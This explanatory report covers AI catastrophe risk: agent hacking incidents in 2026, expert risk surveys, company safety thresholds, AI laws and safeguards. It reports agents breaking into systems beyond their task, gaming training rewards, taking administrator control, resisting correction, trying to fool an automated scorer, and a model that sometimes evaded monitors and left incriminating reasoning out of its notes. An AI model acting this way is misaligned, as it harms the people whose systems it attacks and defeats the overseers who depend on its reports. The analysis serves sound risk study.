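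An AI agent can carry out an attack autonomously even when a human ordered it. In November Google reported that Russian-speaking hackers had set up agents to find and exploit software flaws with no further human help, according to the Ukrainian news report *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку* (Інше ТВ, 2026). That was misuse, because the hackers wanted the attacks. In December Perplexity, an AI search company, blocked an autonomous agent seeking its cloud login details. Related attacks obtained such details at two other companies, according to *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (The Hacker News, 2026). The December attacks count as unordered, like the Hugging Face breach, only if no human chose the targets.

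### Misaligned agents or careless tests?

Some critics of the industry blame many of these incidents on poor security at AI companies, Associated Press reports. Anthropic similarly considers its own cases closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. Its models had instructions to break into something and false information about what was real, so on this view their behavior is less surprising than the fact that someone left the connection open.

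The conditions of the tests support this reading. The developers had removed safeguards that are in the versions customers use, and some had set tasks that the agents could not complete honestly. OpenAI repeated its test with the instructions and software from its commercial products and found that the models' tendency to attack outside systems could fall by more than 99 percent. According to the legal news service Out-Law, AISI had not told its agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet.

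But OpenAI's records also show agents hacking when their tasks did not involve hacking. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to online files it couldn't open. The agent tried to attack an internal system to get internet access. Another agent had to make a post on a practice social media site show a particular time, which the site had no way to set. The agent took administrator control of its computer and used it to change the time.

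OpenAI found that its training had rewarded some of this behaviour, and that agents probed forbidden systems more often as one training run went on. This is specification gaming, with more serious consequences than when a game-playing agent drove its boat in circles. The developers wanted models to keep working on hard problems, but in some cases they also trained the models to break the rules when stuck.

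Agents' behavior after they learned that they were causing trouble provides more evidence of misalignment. The Hugging Face attackers knew that their target was off limits. Anthropic's October review of the AISI incident found that Mythos 5 was very hard to turn back after it had started attacking, even when the company warned the model that it had gone wrong and that real people were involved. Impossible tasks don't fully explain AISI's results either, because in some runs the agents had everything they needed to succeed legitimately.

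The two readings are compatible for the Hugging Face breach, since either better isolation or agents that respected the limits of their task would have prevented it. OpenAI accepts that its models were misaligned, but calls the breach an outlier caused by a rare combination of events. It may be less rare than OpenAI suggests, because agents facing a task they couldn't complete by permitted means also caused trouble at AISI and Epoch AI in May. The Anthropic cases fit the security reading better, apart from Opus 4.7's decision to continue. Too little is public about the Google and Meta cases to say which reading fits them.

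There may also be a structural cause. AISI says its settings were common practice among organisations that test advanced AI. If so, replacing the people who ran any one test might not have changed much, which is Zwetsloot and Dafoe's criterion for a structural risk.

The readings suggest different remedies. If poor containment is the whole problem, developers can mostly solve it with sealed test environments and closer monitoring. But an agent that schedules maintenance at a power company has to be connected to the company's systems, so its owners also have to rely on it to stay within its task. Commercial safeguards help, but even cutting failures by 99 percent may not be enough at a large scale. If one run in 100 would go wrong without safeguards, 100 in every million would still go wrong with them.

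It is also unclear whether the problem is getting better. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic because the newest of its three models was the one that stopped, and says its latest models are less likely to take destructive actions. But three incidents are too few to establish a trend. Associated Press reports that in September OpenAI delayed the release of a more capable model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns that included unauthorised behaviour, so more capable models do not necessarily behave better.

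Out-Law reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off powerful products. This is hard to believe of the Hugging Face breach, because the victim announced it before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. But the companies have an interest in how people interpret the incidents, which is a reason to want outside investigators. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent researchers to study the motives behind the most serious incidents and how training produced them. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

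The agents that attacked Hugging Face sought access because they thought it would help them or other agents pass a test. Some even took risks likely to make them fail their own tasks, so that other agents could learn something. The 2026 attacks don't show that the agents had a lasting goal of gaining power. They support the early steps of the argument about loss of control, in which training on an imperfect measure leads an agent to seek access that nobody meant it to have, but they provide little evidence about the last step, in which people can't stop the agent.

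### Why the damage was modest

None of these attacks is known to have hurt anyone or reached the computers that run physical equipment. In each case, people regained control or the agents failed. The limited damage in 2026 is reassuring, but it had different causes, some less reassuring than others.

One reason is that the agents were not trying to do damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" but was finding out what it could do. Agents seeking information have little reason to delete it or switch off the servers that hold it. The agents in these attacks could probably have done much more harm with the access they had gained. The agent with the maintenance backlog, by contrast, would have a reason to take equipment offline.

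Luck may also have played a part. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time, including all those METR had identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but suspects some outside process ended them. Hugging Face did not shut out the rest until the following day, so the attack might have gone further if the coordinators had kept running. AISI's agents failed partly because one maintainer was suspicious, and AISI thinks the margin was narrow in several cases.

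The known cases are probably also an undercount. An attack that stole little and broke nothing would be easy to miss. Anthropic found its incidents only by searching old records, up to three months after the first one, and neither of the two victims it had managed to reach had noticed anything. Google's three breaches happened in May and became public in September, after a newspaper asked about them.

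There is no reliable figure for how often AI agents carry out unordered attacks. Six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic checked led to a breach, or about one in 23,500. At AISI, about one run in 12 included an unapproved action, but most of these were failed attempts. The conditions also differed. AISI's agents had open internet access and a hard task, while many of Anthropic's may have had no way to reach the internet. A power company could not use either figure to estimate how often an agent doing ordinary work would misbehave.

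The Hugging Face attack is more informative about coordination, which GovAI considers the main obstacle to a week-long blackout. Hundreds of agents divided up the work, appointed coordinators and passed on what they had learned, with no human in charge. METR thinks they achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have. But they duplicated work, raised false alarms and spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist. They attacked only one company and made no serious effort to hide from the people running it, because they were trying to hide from the automated scorer. A large blackout would require attackers to stay hidden at dozens or hundreds of guarded sites.

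## Which kind of catastrophe do experts think more likely?

None of the 2026 attacks that no one ordered came close to a catastrophe, so they can't show how likely one is. Most estimates come from asking experts. In a large survey from late 2025, experts on average put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 21 percent for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks and about 17 percent for misalignment. That gap is too small to establish with much confidence which is more likely, and the survey's definition of catastrophe includes some events that kill few people or none.

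### How the survey worked

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which panelists answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers between rounds. Anonymity makes them less likely to defer to famous colleagues. Comparing reasons also clears up disagreements caused only by reading a question differently.

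The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries. They gave their first ratings in September 2025 and could explain them. In October and again in November, they saw charts of everyone's ratings and the reasons behind them, and could revise their own ratings. All three rounds were completed by 214 of the experts.

The experts rated 24 risks, ranging from toxic content and loss of privacy to weapons and misalignment. "Weapons and cyberattacks" is the risk that people will deliberately use AI to hack or to make or use weapons, including biological and nuclear ones. Because this category combines cyberwar and bioterrorism, the survey can't show which of the two the experts thought more likely.

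For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone who gave 20 points to the top level thought there was a 20 percent chance of catastrophe by late 2030. The experts did this once for "business as usual", in which companies and governments take no further precautions against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which they take cost-effective precautions. The table gives the average chance of catastrophe for five of the risks, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

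| Risk | Type of cause | Business as usual | With mitigations | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Misuse, misalignment or accident | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% | 120 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Misuse | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% | 84 |
| Power centralisation | Mostly structural | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% | 80 |
| Misalignment | Misalignment | About 17% | 9% | 125 |
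| Competitive dynamics | Structural | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% | 68 |

The 17 percent for misalignment is an inference. Saeri and colleagues report that mitigations reduced the chance by eight percentage points, to 9 percent.

The experts estimated that precautions would reduce the danger from weapons and cyberattacks by a little over two-fifths and the danger from misalignment by a little under half, so they did not think one much easier to prevent than the other. They expected the most improvement in competitive dynamics, where companies or states race to build AI at the expense of safety. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately described the mitigations only briefly, so the experts may have had different policies in mind.

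### Why the order settles little

The figure of 17 percent is well within the interval for weapons and cyberattacks. If the average for misalignment is about as precise as the one for dangerous capabilities, two groups of experts with the same views could easily differ by four points just because of who took part.

The intervals also don't account for the chance that the whole panel is wrong. Its members were specialists in AI risk, without a track record of accurate forecasts, and some had nominated themselves. Of the 826 people whose invitations Saeri and colleagues could track, only a fifth completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who worry about AI were probably more likely to take part, which would make all the figures too high, though not necessarily by the same amount.

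The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the figures for weapons and for misalignment come from partly different people. As a result, the published figures could rank the two risks in the opposite order from the experts' own rankings. Suppose the weapons specialists would give weapons 21 percent and misalignment 25 percent, while the misalignment specialists would give weapons 12 percent and misalignment 17 percent. Both groups think misalignment is the greater danger. But if each group rated only its own subject, the published figures would be 21 percent for weapons and 17 percent for misalignment.

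The "dangerous capabilities" category makes the comparison even harder because it covers abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design, whether the harm comes from a malicious person, a misaligned system or a malfunction. Saeri and colleagues say that an AI system helping someone make a bioweapon could plausibly belong in both this category and the weapons category.

The way this category is divided can determine which danger appears more likely. Suppose it contained only misuse and misalignment, and none of the categories overlapped. If misuse accounted for half of the 21.5 percent, the totals would be about 32 percent for misuse and 28 percent for misalignment. If misuse accounted for a quarter, the totals would be about 26 percent for misuse and 33 percent for misalignment. The real categories overlap, so these totals are too high, and nobody knows which division is closer to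 what the experts had in mind.

We can't add up the rest of the list to compare intended with unintended harm either. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85 percent. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the results this way, because they never asked the experts about the combined chance and the risks are probably linked. For instance, a race between companies could lead one of them to release a misaligned model that then attacks a power grid, and that single disaster could count under three headings.

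In one question, all the experts saw the full list of 24 risks and chose up to three that concerned them most, which avoids the problem of different raters. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 percent of experts, followed by power centralisation at 23.5 percent. Misalignment was not among the top five. This is some evidence that experts in general worry more about misuse, although nearly three-quarters of them did not choose weapons and cyberattacks. The question also measures concern, which may depend on how familiar or urgent a danger seems as well as how likely it is.

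Large companies also seem more familiar with misuse. A companion study, *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Weapons and cyberattacks were among the five AI risks the companies acknowledged most often, while almost none acknowledged dangerous capabilities. Even among developers of general-purpose AI, only 15 percent acknowledged misalignment, compared with 85 percent for discrimination. Companies choose what to publish for their own reasons, so these findings are better evidence of which risks they are willing to discuss than of which risks are likely.

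### A million deaths or $100 billion

In the survey, an event was catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. Other harms, such as a global collapse of democracy, could also qualify. MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the survey, has published the full scale, which covers ten kinds of harm. If an event caused several kinds, the experts had to rate it at the highest level that any of those harms reached. A cyberattack that cost $200 billion and killed nobody would therefore be a catastrophe.

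Putting the two thresholds on the same level implies an exchange rate between money and lives:

$100 billion ÷ 1 million deaths = $100,000 per death

The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $13.2 million in 2023, 132 times the value implied by the survey's thresholds. It bases this "value of a statistical life" on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. At that value, a million deaths would equal $13.2 trillion. A figure for the whole world would be lower, because most people are poorer than Americans, but even a tenth of the American value is 13 times the survey's.

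The week-long blackout that GovAI describes would reach the financial threshold for a catastrophe, but even 14,000 deaths would be only 1.4 percent of the one million needed to qualify by death toll. A slightly worse blackout and a pandemic as bad as COVID-19, which killed almost 15 million people, would both be at the top level of severity.

Likewise, a misaligned agent that did $100 billion of damage before its owners stopped it would be at the same level as one that killed everybody. An expert who expects expensive accidents and one who expects extinction could therefore give identical answers.

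Saeri and colleagues accept that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not match, and they did not mean to set a monetary value on a life. The lower levels are more consistent. "Substantial" harm starts at one casualty or $1 million, and "severe" harm at about 100 casualties or $100 million, so both imply $1 million per casualty. At that rate, the financial threshold for a catastrophe would have been $1 trillion, which only the most extreme version of the Lloyd's blackout would reach.

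Saeri and colleagues first set an even lower threshold of $10 billion, but raised it after six experts tried out the survey, partly because some AI risks were already causing more than $10 billion of damage a year. Severe harm stops at $10 billion, so the change left a gap between the two levels. NotPetya and the CrowdStrike failure, which cost somewhat more than $10 billion, would fall into it.

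It is also unclear whether the damage had to come from a single event. Experts estimated how likely each level of harm was "over the next 5 years", and at least one, writing about discrimination, added up losses across years. If losses are counted this way, AI-enabled cyberattacks that cost $20 billion a year would become a catastrophe by 2030, even if most people would not call any single attack catastrophic.

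The scale's example of catastrophic damage to infrastructure, "multiple countries without power", is also vague. In April 2025, an ordinary grid failure cut off electricity across mainland Spain and Portugal for much of a day, and few people died. An expert who took the example literally might have counted a similar blackout as catastrophic if hackers had caused it, while another might have counted only a blackout that covered a continent.

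News coverage has tended to emphasise the deaths. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens with a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions", although it gives the full definition further down. The experts' answers are compatible with a much smaller chance of a million deaths. In the Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity survey, the median expert's higher estimate for an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people was 1.5 percent a year, or about 7 percent over five years. If that is roughly right, pandemics can explain only a minority of the 21 percent, and much of the rest may come from attacks that are expensive but rarely lethal.

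Some of the 21 percent might also exist without AI. In response to Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a post in which one of the researchers announced the results, a reader named Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk instead of just AI. He suggested that if they would hardly change, AI may just be becoming part of dangers that already existed. The survey has no estimate for a world without AI, so it can't show how much of the danger AI adds.

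### What forecasters say about worse disasters

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which used a much stricter definition of catastrophe. The event had to kill more than 10 percent of humanity, or about 800 million people, within five years. The participants were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and experts on various global dangers. They wrote down their forecasts, then tried to persuade one another in team debates.

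The median superforecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 0.35 percent. The Delphi panel's estimate of 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks is 2,100 times the superforecasters' figure and 60 times the AI experts'.

Much of this difference could come from the definitions. GovAI's blackout would have to be more than 50,000 times as deadly to qualify in the tournament. The participants were also different. The tournament ended just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when AI systems could do much less. There is no way to tell how much each factor contributed.

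The disagreement within the tournament is easier to interpret because both groups answered the same questions. The AI experts thought a catastrophe by 2030 was 35 times as likely as the superforecasters did. For extinction caused by AI by 2100, the median AI expert said 3 percent and the median superforecaster 0.38 percent. Months of debate did little to close the gap. Specialists gave extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good general forecasters did, and Saeri and colleagues cite this pattern as a reason for caution about their own results.

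They also say that their results agree with forecasting websites "within an order of magnitude", a loose standard that 2.1 percent and 21 percent would meet. One question they cite, from the website Metaculus, was whether AI would cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. Those thresholds imply a value of $200 million per death, about 15 times the official American value and 2,000 times the Delphi survey's rate. Two estimates of AI "catastrophe" can therefore be close even when they refer to quite different events.

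Raising the threshold could also change which kind of catastrophe seems more likely. A cyberattack on a power grid could plausibly cost $100 billion, but it probably could not kill 800 million people unless it started a nuclear war. Contagious pathogens and a permanent loss of control over AI could plausibly cause harm on that scale. In the tournament, both groups thought AI was more likely than engineered pathogens to cause human extinction by 2100. But the question about AI did not separate misuse from misalignment, so the result does not show which of the two they considered more likely.

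### Where the evidence is stronger

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 reviews the evidence for different dangers instead of polling its authors on how likely they are. The evidence was strongest for cyber misuse, where the panel found that criminals and state-linked hackers were already using AI in real operations. The evidence on biological weapons was less direct. Several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help.

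The panel judged that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control, but that some of the necessary abilities, such as working independently, were improving. It also found that experts disagreed widely about how likely a loss of control was.

Misuse is better documented than loss of control, but most of the documented cases are crime and spying that did limited damage. They show that people will use AI to do harm, but they are much weaker evidence of whether people could black out a third of a country. A lack of evidence is also less reassuring for loss of control than for misuse, because loss of control would depend on abilities that AI systems are only starting to acquire.

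Both the panel's report and the Delphi survey came before Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attacks and before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Mythos Preview's results are a reason to raise estimates of the risk of misuse, and the Hugging Face attack is a reason to do the same for misalignment. One Delphi participant doubted in 2025 that AI tools were advanced enough to create their own goals. Another expected that by 2030 AI could do engineering tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours, which would allow sustained cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. That prediction was about misaligned AI, so at least one expert rating unintended catastrophe had a cyberattack in mind.

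## What do company thresholds and laws count as catastrophe, and what do they miss?

An AI company deciding whether to release a model needs a way to measure its danger, whereas the Delphi panel could rate the danger of misalignment without agreeing on how to measure it. Most companies test how much the model could help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. If the model does well enough on these tests, it crosses a capability threshold and the company is supposed to take extra precautions.

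### How biology and cyber became the standard tests

Anthropic published its first policy of this kind in September 2023. It describes the policy as a set of if-then commitments, under which the company would introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level of ability. Its examples all concern people who want to do harm. The ability is biological knowledge that could help someone make a dangerous weapon, and the safeguards are measures against misuse and theft of the model.

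At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the frameworks that twelve companies had published. Most companies scored close to zero for commitments to look for dangers that weren't already on their lists.

An if-then commitment is useful only if someone can check whether its condition has been met. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria for the dangers the company tracks most closely. Each danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The three areas that meet these criteria are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself.

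An earlier version of OpenAI's framework tracked an AI system's ability to copy itself, gather resources and resist being shut down. OpenAI moved this ability to a list for further research because its account of how the ability would lead to harm was not yet mature enough. The criteria also tend to exclude harm that builds up slowly and is still reversible, as in the early stages of gradual disempowerment.

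### Harm, capability and cost

A threshold can describe the harm a model would add, what the model can do, or how much money it would save an attacker. For example, Magic, a company that builds AI for programmers, tests whether a model makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert to find unknown software flaws or break critical infrastructure, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026).

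The table shows how five larger companies define their thresholds. They revise these documents often, so it gives the date of each version.

| Company and document | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) | Capability. High: helps novices make known weapons. Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or makes one without human help | Capability. High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws. Critical: does this with unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack by itself | Capability. Top tier: outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods and can evade monitoring |
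| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) | Capability. CB-1: helps people with basic training make and use weapons. CB-2: replaces world-leading specialists in developing new ones | No threshold | Capability and access: could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.0 (September 2025) | Harm: helps attackers with low or medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | Harm: helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm | Capability: reasons and hides its actions well enough that it might undermine human control |
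| Meta, *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) | Harm: outcomes such as the spread of known weapons to less skilled people | Harm, capability and cost: for example, automatically takes over a well-protected company network for much less than criminals charge | No threshold in this version |
| xAI, *Risk Management Framework* (2025) | None of the three: the model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests | No threshold; relies on refusals | None of the three: the model must lie less than half the time on a test of honesty |

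Suppose a model reduces the cost of finding an unknown flaw in a widely used controller from $500,000 to $60,000. This roughly eightfold reduction would fall short of Magic's tenfold threshold. The model could still count as High at OpenAI if it found and exploited such flaws by itself. Google DeepMind would need to estimate how many attackers would use the model and how much damage they would do. The companies could therefore reach different decisions even if they agreed on every test result.

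Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) make the same point about OpenAI and Google DeepMind in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They propose converting cyber and biological thresholds into expected harm per year, adjusted for how a company releases its model. An open-weight model, for example, could add more harm than one that only vetted customers can use. Their figures for cyberattacks are illustrative assumptions, and they found too little evidence to set a figure for biological weapons.

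xAI's numbers are easy to check but measure something else. A model that answers few restricted requests may still have dangerous knowledge, which somebody could get at by removing the safeguards. And a model could lie 49 percent of the time on the honesty test and pass.

The thresholds for loss of control are generally the least developed. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. Meta's 2025 framework has a gap in this area, but the company said in April 2026 that it had tested its Muse Spark model for loss of control. Stelling and colleagues found that companies mostly offered open research directions instead of specific precautions against losing control. They scored the frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest was Anthropic's 34 percent. The scores cover written commitments from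 2025, so a company's actual practice could be better or worse.

### Two thresholds in use

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was developing. It confirmed the classification on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra got a perfect score on a test of exploiting known flaws, but it might have seen some answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and exploited two unreported flaws. In a separate expert-led assessment, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

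These results show that Astra can break into some very well-protected software, but the threshold is about capability, so they don't measure how much damage attackers would do with Astra.

OpenAI's framework calls for the company to stop developing a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks and held back larger training runs for longer. It continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On 3 September it began releasing Astra, but limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The threshold slowed OpenAI down, but the company itself judged whether its safeguards were sufficient. It was also rewriting the framework because its models were reaching levels that had been hypothetical when it wrote most of the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI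 to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Anthropic's two biological and chemical thresholds apply to different kinds of attacker. CB-1 covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's definitions, reports that Mythos Preview had probably crossed this threshold. CB-2 covers new weapons, and Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed it.

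Anthropic changed the wording of CB-2 on 26 May 2026, about two weeks before it published that judgment. The old wording covered models that could help moderately resourced teams that have expert support. Under the new wording, a model must be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it also found that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which seems closer to the old wording than to the new one.

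Anthropic's policy once described destructive cyberattacks as a possible danger and left the threshold to be decided later. Anterola and colleagues found that the February 2026 version dropped the subject. Anthropic still limited Mythos Preview to trusted organisations because of its hacking ability, which shows that a company can take precautions without a threshold, but it has not promised to do so next time.

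### Fifty people or a billion dollars

OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The week-long blackout GovAI describes would probably qualify because of the deaths, but $100 billion of damage would not be enough by itself.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets a much lower threshold than OpenAI's. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. GovAI's proposed $10 billion threshold falls between the two. Dividing the law's dollar threshold by its casualty threshold gives $20 million per casualty, which is much closer to the American government's value of a life than the Delphi survey's rate is.

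The size of the harm is only half of California's definition. The AI model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

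Under the second condition, a blackout that hackers caused with a model's help would apparently not count if they supervised the model closely, however many people died, but the same blackout would count if an unsupervised agent caused it, whether or not anyone had ordered it. California's cyber category therefore covers some unintended catastrophes, even though people usually think of cyberattacks as misuse.

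New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature originally set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, but the amended Act largely follows California's definition, with the same threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

The European Union's AI Act covers a risk from the most capable general-purpose models if it could spread widely and seriously affect health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It sets no minimum number of deaths. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, names loss of control as one of four risks. It defines this as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists misalignment, deception and self-replication among the possible sources. Companies that sign must assess this risk even if no weapon or cyberattack is involved.

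OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* combines the European list with California's figures, while its *Preparedness Framework* keeps its own, higher threshold. An incident that killed 100 people would therefore count as severe harm under the first but not the second.

Some unintended catastrophes would not meet California's definition. If an AI model underestimated demand for electricity in a heatwave and caused a deadly blackout, the blackout would not count because the model would not have made a weapon, committed anything like a crime or escaped anyone's control. Many small disruptions that weakened a country over ten years would not count either, because they would not be a single incident. The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which might include developing a cyber agent like the one in Dubber and Lazar's scenario.

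The rules for reporting actual incidents have a similar gap. California requires developers to report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face caused neither. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless it happened in a test designed to provoke it. It is debatable whether this rule would cover agents trying to fool an automated scorer.

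Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act sets a level of ability at which a developer must stop. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation. A company with a vague framework is less likely to break it. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often use phrases such as "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development, which makes it hard for an outsider to prove a violation.

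### Do the precautions work when the model is the danger?

A threshold that measures the danger from hackers or terrorists could still help against misalignment if it triggers the right precautions. OpenAI's thresholds partly do this. A model that reaches High in biology must have safeguards against misuse before release, and OpenAI must protect it from theft. A model that reaches High in cyber must also have safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses it widely inside the company. OpenAI added this requirement because a model that can hack might disable the systems that monitor it.

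The table compares six precautions. A company's thresholds trigger some of them, but DNA companies and infrastructure owners would have to take the last two.

| Precaution | Does it work against a malicious person? | Does it work when the model is the danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and user screening | Yes, but imperfectly | Refusal training may help; user screening does not |
| Restricted access to the model | Yes | Only by limiting where the model runs |
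| Security of model weights | Yes, against theft | Partly, by making it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere |
| Containment and monitoring | Partly | Yes, unless the model can break out or hide what it is doing |
| DNA-synthesis screening | Yes, if the attacker has to order DNA | Yes, under the same condition |
| Hardened infrastructure | Yes | Yes, but less so if the model already has access |

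Companies train models to refuse harmful requests, and their filters block many of the requests that the models don't refuse. When OpenAI tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, the model refused 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59 percent chance of getting help from Astra at least once. Filters and account bans should reduce that chance.

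But the agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't responding to a malicious request. Checking users' identities wouldn't have helped, since the user was OpenAI. Filters that check a model's actions as well as users' requests are more useful, and OpenAI believes its commercial safeguards would have prevented the attack.

Restricting access has the same weakness, because a developer can withhold a model from the public and still run thousands of copies itself. Nearly all the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased model. Limiting the model's own permissions, as Stix and colleagues recommend, would be more effective.

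Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. OpenAI protects them with encryption, access controls and a rule that several people must approve certain actions. These measures are mainly meant to stop spies and thieves. They could also stop a misaligned model from copying itself to an outside computer, but not from causing harm from the computer it is supposed to run on.

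Companies' most direct precaution against a misaligned model is to combine containment, which means sealing off the computers on which the model works, with monitoring of its actions and written reasoning. OpenAI tested Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, on situations modelled on the Hugging Face attack. Astra never tried to break into the surrounding systems, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56 percent of the tests. This is encouraging, but it mainly shows that OpenAI had dealt with a failure it already knew about.

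The same model may also be harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could sometimes sabotage a task without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI has seen this behavior mostly when it asked for it, and found Astra less likely to break safety rules overall. Still, a company that relies on reading a model's reasoning has less protection if the model can leave things out.

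Monitoring can also disrupt ordinary users' work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may mistakenly stop legitimate work, including long agent tasks unrelated to hacking. If they stopped a power company's agent halfway through a job, the company would have a reason to want weaker monitoring.

Companies that make DNA to order can check both the customer and the genetic sequence. An order for part of a dangerous virus is suspicious whether a terrorist or a misaligned AI system placed it, so screeners don't need to know who is behind it or why. However, a very capable AI system might deceive the people who check customers, and screening doesn't prevent cyberattacks or pathogen leaks from a state laboratory that makes its own DNA.

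Hardened infrastructure includes offline controllers, separate networks and equipment that people can operate by hand. These make an attack harder for a hostile state or an escaped agent, and manual controls also help after a faulty update. Separating networks is less useful against the agent with the maintenance backlog, because the power company gave it access. A safety device that prevents too many substations from being switched off at once would still work.

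DNA screening and hardened infrastructure also work even if nobody notices that a model has crossed a threshold. A model with unremarkable test scores can still cause an accident if enough hospitals or power companies depend on it. But neither precaution would prevent companies from gradually handing over their decisions to AI.

### Could better alignment make misuse worse?

Some precautions might reduce one danger while increasing the other. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that this applies to many current methods for alignment, which means making an AI system do what its designers or users want. They focus mainly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI system better than people at virtually all intellectual work, though they think a milder version of the problem might apply to current systems.

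Their argument starts with a dilemma. A misaligned AGI might take power from humanity because power is useful for almost any goal. An aligned AGI would do what certain people wanted, and they might use it to dominate everyone else. A would-be dictator would find it hard to use an AGI that ignored instructions, so successful alignment removes an obstacle to misuse.

A plan to destroy a power grid depends on an AI system's reliability just as a plan to repair one does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plan has ten steps and fails if the system departs from its instructions at any of them. If the system follows instructions half the time at each step, the plan succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. If it follows them 99 percent of the time, the plan succeeds about 90 percent of the time.

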